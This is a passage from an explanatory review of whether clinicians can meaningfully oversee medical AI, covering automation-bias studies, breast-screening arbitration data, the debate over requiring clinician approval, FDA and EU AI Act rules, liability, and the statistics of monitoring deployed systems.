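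Participants in this experiment could detect the AI's errors by listening. Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation. These first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than participants' answers with the AI. So participants heard enough to answer correctly but changed some correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendation.

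Making people commit to an answer first did not prevent this, though it is supposed to. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were as good as before.

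Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Yet the last block contained an additional warning sign, as the on-screen picture of each heart sound came from a different recording than the sound itself.

No real system is likely to go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine as well as a recording. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong recommendations. But real conditions might make the task harder, since a slow decline is easier to miss and doctors are often tired or rushed.

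Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the clinician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. With AI support, participants did no better than the AI alone when it was good, and did worse than a clinician alone when it was bad.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence points the other way. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

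| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists than of how often it does so at work.

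An AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is worrying because a missing prompt doesn't alert the reader to the AI's mistake.

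In a further experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the software with a trusted colleague might therefore not remove the bias.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by a model's errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. For half of them, the model's suggestions contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

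### Dismissing correct flags

In breast screening, by contrast, radiologists often dismiss what the AI flags. ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study that compared readings with and without AI on the same mammograms, had two radiologists and an AI read the images of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman. The table combines figures from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

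| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman when a colleague flagged her as when the AI did. Yet among the women they recalled, the AI's flags were over six times as likely to be right. Karin Dembrower, who led the study, and her colleagues conclude that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other, and that this may hide some of the AI's benefit.

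Part of the gap in cancer rates must come from selection, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious twentieth of the AI's flags will find more cancer per recall than one that recalls a seventh. But if the panel had recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by the AI, and none of the additional women had cancer, about 7% of the recalled women would still have had it, twice the rate for a single radiologist's flags. The comparison rests on only 19 cancers among the AI's flags and nine among the radiologist's, though, and the advantage shrank to 13% against about 3% when Dembrower's team counted only invasive cancers. The AI's flags included about 11 invasive cancers and the radiologist's about eight, so most of the AI's additional cancers were in situ.

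A low recall rate doesn't prove that radiologists mistrust the AI, either. Dembrower and her colleagues point out that the AI may have been flagging signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. When a cancer is invisible to radiologists, both explanations lead to the same decision, because a panel that fully trusted its own eyes would dismiss the flag even if it had no prejudice against software.

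When the panel dismisses an AI flag, it also forgoes the tests that would show whether it was right. A recalled woman has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, so the panel soon learns whether the flag was a false alarm. The panel sent the other 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged back to routine screening. If 1% of them had cancer, the panel dismissed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 it found. The radiologists would not have noticed, because nearly all the AI errors they learned about were false alarms. That experience could easily lead them to trust the AI less than they should.

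Interval cancers would reveal some of the mistakes. Dembrower's team planned to count them once enough time had passed, but had not yet done so as of the 2025 paper.

### What happened after other dismissals

Norwegian researchers have followed up many suspicious findings that radiologists flagged and then dismissed without using AI. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. If either radiologist suspected something, they discussed the case and either recalled the woman or dismissed the suspicion. The researchers then counted interval cancers over two years. The rates in the last column are calculated from their counts.

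| Outcome of screening | Women | Interval cancers | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither radiologist suspected anything | 437,096 | 735 | 1.7 |
| Suspicion dismissed after discussion | 30,242 | 117 | 3.9 |
| Recalled, and no cancer found | 16,756 | 59 | 3.5 |

After adjustment for age and whether it was the woman's first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as when neither radiologist had suspected anything. The dismissed suspicions were therefore informative. But over 99% of the dismissals were not followed by an interval cancer, so most were probably right.

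The bottom row makes it harder to blame the dismissals for the extra cancers. Women whom doctors recalled and examined further had almost as many interval cancers as women whose flags doctors dismissed. Some women may have a higher risk or breasts that are harder to read. The researchers also did not check whether the later cancer was in the breast that had looked suspicious. Recalling more women might still have helped a little, since 20% of the interval cancers in the recalled group were in situ, compared with 3% in the dismissed group.

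Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for an AI's flags in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second of the two usual readers with a Google AI. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers looked at the images and the AI's marks and decided whether they would recall the woman. The researchers already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis in the following 39 months, so they could check whether a flag the readers dismissed had been correct.

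The table shows how often the arbitrators overruled the AI. The numbers of flagged cancers are estimates from the published percentages.

| What the AI had flagged | Flags | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cancer that radiologists found at the original screening | about 330 | 13 | 4% |
| A cancer that was found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer within 39 months | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

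The arbitrators accepted almost every flag on a cancer that radiologists had found at the time. But they overruled flags on later cancers about as often as false alarms, so the formula's *w* and *r* were almost equal, as expected when nobody can tell the two apart. The match isn't exact, because one centre recalled women without arbitration when the AI and the human reader agreed. Arbitrators therefore probably overruled the flags on somewhat more than 76% of the later cancers they saw.

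Arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags on 93 cancers. Of the 84 whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in 24. In the rest, it had also marked other areas or had found only one of several cancers. Some of the cancers found three years later may not have existed at the first screening, and a recall might not have found the smallest ones.

Arbitration nevertheless removed most of the AI's potential to find cancer early. The human reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening, but after arbitration only 9% and 8% were still flagged. That was not much more than the 6% and 5.5% that two human readers with arbitration achieved. But arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. For every flagged cancer the arbitrators dismissed, they spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall, a trade-off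 many screening programmes would accept.

Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for the dismissals. The AI often marked harmless calcifications, and it put almost three times as many false marks on the cancers that arbitrators dismissed as on those they agreed to recall. A reader who has just rejected two false marks may be less inclined to believe the third. The researchers also suggest that readers may not have seen why the AI recommended a recall.

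### Whether people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises the main result: on average, the combination did not outperform the better of the two alone. The medical reference service epocrates adds that the combination helped when people were better than the model. The override formula gives the same result, since a less accurate AI leaves more errors to correct and fewer right answers to override by mistake.

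Clinical studies show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Cardiologists who used EchoNext's score, for example, improved but remained less accurate than the score alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

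In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that were right, but the trial did not test these explanations.

Better software design can close some of the gap. The trial *From Tool to Teammate* gave clinicians a customised version of GPT that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and criticised both. They scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than clinicians using conventional resources. Whether they saw the AI's diagnosis before or after forming their own made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues found larger gains when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged first. These results and the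 heart-sound experiment suggest that judging first is a weak safeguard, at least for accuracy.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A mark on a mammogram or a colonoscopy screen directs the doctor to a spot they can inspect in seconds. Checking a diagnosis from a language model takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, so a doctor who couldn't have found the answer may not recognise it either. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but it fits both sets of results. It also implies that REDMOD flags are particularly ill-suited to human review, because they give the doctor no spot to inspect and no argument to follow.

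*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* objects that the pooled experiments took too little account of learning. People might get better at deciding when to trust an AI with more practice and feedback on their mistakes. The criticism is reasonable, and Warren and colleagues also recommend showing readers what happened to the women whose flags they judged. But feedback on a dismissed pancreas flag would come late, if at all, and it would improve radiologists' judgement only if they could learn to notice a difference between right and wrong flags. Otherwise, it could teach them only how often the flags are right.

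### Explanations

Clinicians tend to want reasons for an AI system's recommendations. In interviews by Hassan and colleagues, also described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinical professionals regarded the ability to understand and override a recommendation as a non-negotiable safety feature. Developers often respond with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, or with a short written justification.

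Sánchez warns that most such explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction. They can change when the image changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A persuasive explanation may therefore make a clinician trust the AI more without helping them spot its errors. Sánchez rates the evidence for this as only a preliminary signal and prefers models simple enough for people to follow directly.

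An explanation can expose an error if it refers to something the clinician can check. If the AI marks a calcium deposit that hasn't changed in six years, a radiologist has good reason to reject the mark. If the mark is on tissue that looks normal, the radiologist knows where the AI found its signal but not whether the signal means cancer. Even a completely faithful account of a REDMOD score would be a list of 40 texture measurements, and no radiologist knows from experience what values a healthy pancreas should have.

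For such outputs, a well-calibrated probability would be more useful than a reason. In Warren's study, Google's tool showed arbitrators boxes without scores, so a barely suspicious area looked the same as a highly suspicious one. Warren and colleagues propose adding a confidence value to each box. Readers still couldn't verify a flag, but the value could help them decide which flags to follow.

### Losing the skill to check

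Overriding visible errors takes skill, which clinicians may lose if software does part of the work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks possible adenomas on the screen helps doctors find them. In one randomised trial, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

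Budzyń and colleagues studied how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after it had come into routine use. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

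Sánchez doesn't consider this proof of lost skill, because the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed between the periods, for instance if doctors began using the AI for patients in whom they most expected to find something. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. The study covered 19 doctors in one country and is the only direct evidence Sánchez found, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

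Doctors who have become worse at spotting adenomas will override fewer of the AI's visible misses and do worse when the software is unavailable. Their loss of skill makes no difference to errors that no clinician could ever detect. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may still be worth the extra time to keep clinicians in practice, even though it didn't improve their accuracy.

### What an override can still do

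Clinicians often know things about a case that the software doesn't. They can see that a photograph is blurred, shows the wrong eye or never uploaded, and they can reject an output based on the wrong image without knowing what the AI detected. Some of these checks are better left to software. Google's tool automatically excluded women with implants and those without the standard four images, who together made up 8.7% of the London group. People may also not be very reliable at these checks. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants still followed 42% of the AI's recommendations, although every recommendation was wrong and the pictures didn't match the sounds.

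Clinicians can also consider information the AI didn't use. Google's tool didn't analyse older mammograms, but the arbitrators could look at them when they were available. A radiologist who knows that a patient recently had pancreatitis might reasonably doubt a flag based on the texture of the pancreas. But extra information doesn't always improve the decision. Older images were available for about three-quarters of the flagged cancers that Warren's arbitrators wrongly dismissed, and in about two-thirds of those cases the readers said the images had changed their decision. A slow-growing cancer can look the same for years, so an unchanged image may reassure a reader too much.

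A patient's wishes can justify an override even when the AI is right. A frail 88-year-old with a REDMOD flag might decline an endoscopy and years of scans, even if the flag were certain to be correct. The override formula would count this as a lost right answer, although the patient would be getting the care they chose.

For this reason, a record that a doctor overrode the AI isn't very informative unless it includes the reason. Sánchez cites Sokol's recommendation, in an article on professional ethics, that doctors should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an output other than that the AI produced it, and should write that reason down. If the record distinguishes "patient declined" from "nothing visible on the scan", researchers can follow up the patients whose flags doctors dismissed because they saw nothing, and find out how many had cancer.

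## Should a clinician still have to approve the output?

Clinicians can reject an output because the software analysed the wrong image, or because the patient doesn't want treatment. In 2026, physicians and ethicists disagreed about whether that is reason enough to make a clinician approve every output. Doubts about the requirement date back to at least 2024, when Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter warned against depending on doctors' watchfulness in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. They suggested design changes to make that watchfulness more effective, whereas some newer critics want to stop depending on it.

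### The case for AI working alone

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued against requiring a clinician's approval in *JAMA* in August 2026. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI already matches or beats physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a human who checks its work will probably make the results worse.

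In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel imagined an AI that is right 99.9% of the time and pointed out that doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors". By the override formula in the previous section, those doctors would have to be 999 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to fix as many errors as they introduce. When an error is undetectable, they are no more likely to override the wrong output than a right one.

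Most of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from tests on paper or with actors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a set of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors normally have all three, so the real gap is probably smaller.

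One of the cited trials did involve real treatment. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under a physician's usual care. But blood sugar readings soon show whether an insulin dose is working, so this result is weak evidence about tasks where it takes years to learn whether a decision was right.

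epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the authors dismiss an unfavourable meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair objection, since the models have improved a lot. But it also applies to the 2024 meta-analysis behind their claim about human review, which can't show how clinicians work with current models.

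Two of the authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

The paper makes an exception for radiology, where it accepts that people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists. Its argument therefore doesn't directly cover REDMOD or the breast-screening tools, although the problem of undetectable errors is most acute with these tools.

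### Approval as a transfer of responsibility

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) also rejects approval as a safeguard, but without claiming that AI is better than doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the endocrinologist follows the flag, the patient could have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it requires extra documentation and, if the flag was right, delays a cancer diagnosis and may expose the endocrinologist to liability.

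The endocrinologist didn't build the tool and can't inspect how it works, but has become the final guarantor of its safety. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this moves responsibility from developers to doctors who are already short of time, and that patients can't rely on the doctor's review as a failsafe. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) similarly call human review symbolic reassurance in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*.

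Other critics want to fix clinician review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Meeting these conditions would not enable a radiologist to determine whether a REDMOD flag was right.

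### The case for keeping the physician

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, insists that physicians stay involved when AI is used. Its August 2026 framework, which Southwick quotes, makes them responsible for weighing evidence against "each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The AMA has a stake in the matter because it represents the people whose work AI might replace.

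The best argument for requiring approval is that nobody has yet shown that patients do better without a reviewing physician. The cardiologist Eric Topol made this point when he called the *JAMA* essay's claim "unproven". *Medical Economics* adds that language models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for instance on cases with atypical features. Hospitals also need doctors who can work without the software when a power cut or cyberattack takes it offline, as Emanuel himself accepts.

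### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about whether test scores predict patients' health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji responds to Emanuel that hospitals spent decades of quality improvement work measuring whether doctors followed recommended steps, and found that better scores didn't always mean better care. He also cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI decision support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but didn't reduce treatment failures.

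That trial is a good reason to doubt that higher scores will lead to better health. But it tested clinicians who used AI, so it doesn't show how AI would have done alone, and it doesn't support the idea that a clinician's involvement turns good advice into good outcomes. Ranji's demand for evidence on outcomes applies equally to physician approval.

The two sides also differ about what a reviewer adds. Emanuel and his co-authors write about cognitive tasks with a right answer, such as naming a disease, while the AMA emphasises preferences and circumstances that may not appear in the record. Both can be correct, since a patient's wishes affect the choice of treatment but not whether the scan shows cancer. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in the studies where AI alone performed better had never used such systems before,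 so inexperience may explain some of the loss from human involvement.

The remaining disagreement is about accountability, and better accuracy data won't settle it. A patient harmed by a wrong output needs someone to answer for the harm, and the AMA wants that person to be a physician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to holding doctors accountable for errors they had no realistic way to catch.

### What American law requires

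American law doesn't generally require a doctor to approve an AI's output. Instead, it uses a doctor's ability to check the output as one condition for leaving software unregulated. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that decision software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as an ECG waveform.
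- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

REDMOD and EchoNext fail immediately because they analyse images and waveforms. They would also fail the review condition. The FDA wants recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the user can independently understand, which rules out REDMOD's texture measurements.

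The review condition matters most for software that reads only text. A program that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays can show which facts it used, and a doctor can follow the reasoning. A model that predicts pancreatic cancer from a pattern across years of diagnostic codes has no such reasoning to show, although each code is ordinary medical information. In a similar FDA example, software predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the developer adds genetic data whose relevance nobody has established, the software remains a regulated device.

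The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now generally tolerate unregulated software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance previously expected a list of options. The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions, but now because a hurried doctor has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. A language model that diagnoses patients on arrival at an emergency department would therefore probably count as a medical device, even if it explained its diagnoses clearly.

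Software that fails the review condition can still be sold, but it comes under the FDA's device rules, which can require the maker to show evidence of safety and effectiveness first. This is sensible when the software relies on a signal doctors can't see, because studies with a good reference standard can detect errors that a doctor at the screen can't. However, the condition requires only that the software let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, so the software doesn't become a device if a doctor never does.

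### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor, interpret and override them, with oversight measures proportional to the system's risks and autonomy (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and stay aware of automation bias (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output (text reproduced by activeMind.legal).

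None of these clauses requires a clinician to approve each output. A hospital could arguably comply by tracking how often REDMOD's flags prove right and switching it off if its performance drops. But a system could also comply if it had an override button and a warning about automation bias, even though the radiologist cannot know when to press the button. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on what makers must do and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias, and that a duty to make people "aware" is hard to enforce.

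The duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that, under amendments in force since July 2026, it will start applying to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws on 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that this includes medical devices. The amendments largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements but kept medical devices under them. The Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* describes a mechanism for limiting the Act where device law already has similar requirements for AI.

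A separate reform may change this again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating AI medical devices only under device law. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects much of the AI Act's content to return, because the Commission could add AI requirements to device law, taking the Act's oversight rules into account. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal in its vote on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German inspection association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from inspections, but the concern is reasonable while nobody knows what the replacement rules will be.

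### Dividing the work

Hospitals can also divide the work between clinicians and AI, so that clinicians review only some cases or steps. MASAI did this by reserving a second radiologist mainly for the mammograms with the highest AI scores. If the AI wrongly gives a low score to a cancer that no radiologist could see, the patient loses little by not having a second reader. The patient loses more if a second reader might have noticed the cancer.

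*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several other arrangements. Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations and has a general practitioner rate every reply within 15 minutes. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This saves the nurse-midwives' time, but it relies on the software to detect which questions it can't answer, so they never see the ones it answers confidently but wrongly.

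According to The Regulatory Review, Price, the law professor who calls clinicians the last line of defence, recommends that developers test medical AI as an independent tool, with little help from clinicians, and that experts then audit random samples of its work. When the AI relies on a signal that clinicians can't see, the audit would need a definitive test or long follow-up, because rereading the scan would not be enough to check the output.

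### Reviewing an AI's case notes

Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested g-AMIE, a system that talks to the patient but leaves the decision to a doctor. One AI agent questions the patient by text chat, while a second checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. A third writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

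The researchers tested this on 60 scripted cases with actors as patients. For comparison, doctors with a few years' experience and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as g-AMIE. The supervising doctors didn't know who had done each interview. The table combines ratings by independent physicians with diagnostic scores from an automated rater.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
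|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when a person had done the interview. This fits Emanuel's argument that review helps less as the reviewed work gets better. But the supervisors and the independent raters may sometimes have had different, equally defensible opinions, and many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

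The high acceptance rate doesn't show that the review was careful, either. The raters judged the supervisors' decisions appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, mostly because the supervisors hadn't changed things they should have or had changed the wrong things. Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study, but the supervisors found it demanding.

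The supervisors were good at correcting facts that the AI had got wrong. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could find that mistake by reading the transcript. The design is well suited to catching errors of reasoning because it shows the evidence beside the conclusion. It would be much less useful if the note contained a score from a scan in which the doctor could see nothing.

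The study had other limits. The comparison groups had no training in this unusual way of working, which Vedadi and colleagues say probably made them look worse than they are. The cases were also scripted with known answers, so the study couldn't measure what happens when the correct answer becomes known only years later.

### Licences and systems that already act alone

Someone still has to decide when an AI is ready to act without approval. In a *JAMA* article described in Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. They consider the FDA's framework for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems". In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered evaluating generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

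Wachter disagrees with Emanuel about AI's eventual role in care. In a recent book, he argues that the best care will come from physicians with AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Their joint proposal suggests that people can agree that a licence is needed even if they disagree about whether AI should replace clinician review.

Doctors qualify through examinations and supervised practice, and boards can discipline them after complaints. An examination with known answers can test an AI's reasoning, but supervisors and patients can't report an error they don't recognise. A licence for software like REDMOD would therefore also need evidence from patients' later diagnoses.

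Some systems already operate without a clinician's approval, including the eye-screening program LumineticsCore. Its autonomy was easier to justify because its trial used a demanding standard and because a specialist can examine the patients it refers. Patients it wrongly clears get no second check until their next examination.

Utah is moving in stages toward letting AI renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without human approval, through a pilot with the startup Doctronic. As of May 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a person had to review and approve every renewal. The state medical board had called for a suspension in April, saying the program "potentially places Utah citizens at risk", but the agencies in charge refused, citing the safeguards in the agreement. In August, Axios still described autonomous care in Utah as about to begin.

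Starting with full review makes sense for renewals, since a doctor can check the patient's other drugs and recent test results to see whether a renewal is safe. The same schedule would be a poor test for REDMOD, because 100% agreement with radiologists in the first phase would mean that it had found nothing they couldn't see.

### Who is liable when they disagree?

No settled rule divides liability between an AI's maker and a clinician who disagrees with it. Axios describes the question as largely unaddressed, and epocrates notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. In practice, a clinician who makes the final decision is the obvious person to sue. Their exposure depends heavily on which way they decide, as Toro-Tobon's thyroid example shows:

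| | The flag was right | The flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | The patient gets a timely diagnosis | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, which the clinician can justify by the flag |
| Clinician overrides it | The diagnosis comes late, and the record shows a dismissed warning | The patient avoids a biopsy |

A clinician's greatest legal risk is overriding a flag that turns out to be right. This encourages clinicians to follow flags they believe are wrong. In the earlier pancreas example, a radiologist who dismissed every REDMOD flag would leave 73 cancer patients with written evidence of an ignored warning. If the radiologist followed every flag, few of the people with false alarms would have much reason to sue over the extra tests.

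A patient claiming negligence normally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. A competent clinician couldn't have recognised an undetectable error, so a doctor who followed the output might have a good defence. The patient would then have to pursue the maker or the hospital, and might recover nothing if the product had performed as well as its maker promised. A doctor who dismissed a correct flag because they saw nothing on the scan is in a less certain position. That explanation is reasonable today, but it may become weak once trials show that such flags are often right.

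Removing the clinician's approval would at least stop doctors from being blamed for errors nobody could see. If LumineticsCore clears a patient who later loses sight, no clinician approved the result, so any claim over it would have to be against the maker or the practice that used it. Emanuel expects the public to judge such cases more harshly, because people forgive "death by human" more readily than death by machine.

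## Can a deployed system be monitored without the true answers?

Having clinicians approve each output doesn't catch errors they can't detect, so hospitals need another way to notice when software that used to work starts failing. They could count how often it turns out to have been wrong, but for cancer this takes years, even in a large screening programme.

### How long it takes to notice a worse system

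Suppose a breast screening programme normally has 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the rate in MASAI's comparison group. A software update then makes the AI miss more cancers, and the rate rises by a quarter, to 2.2 per 1,000. The programme wants a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. If *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of women it needs is:

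*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.00176 and 0.0022, the formula gives about 61,000 women. The programme would expect 107 interval cancers among them at the old rate and 134 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 125.

MASAI took about 20 months to enrol the 53,000 women in its AI group. At that pace, screening 61,000 women would take almost two years, and the programme would then have to wait two more years for the last interval cancers to appear. Smaller rises take far longer to detect:

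| Rise in interval cancers | New rate per 1,000 | Women needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.94 | 362,000 |
| 25% | 2.20 | 61,000 |
| 50% | 2.64 | 16,000 |
| 100% | 3.52 | 4,600 |

A programme could check the count every month instead of waiting until the end, which would reveal a large rise sooner. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold would have to be stricter. The formula also assumes the programme knows its old rate exactly. If the programme had to compare two groups of women, one screened with the update and one without, it would need about 126,000 in each.

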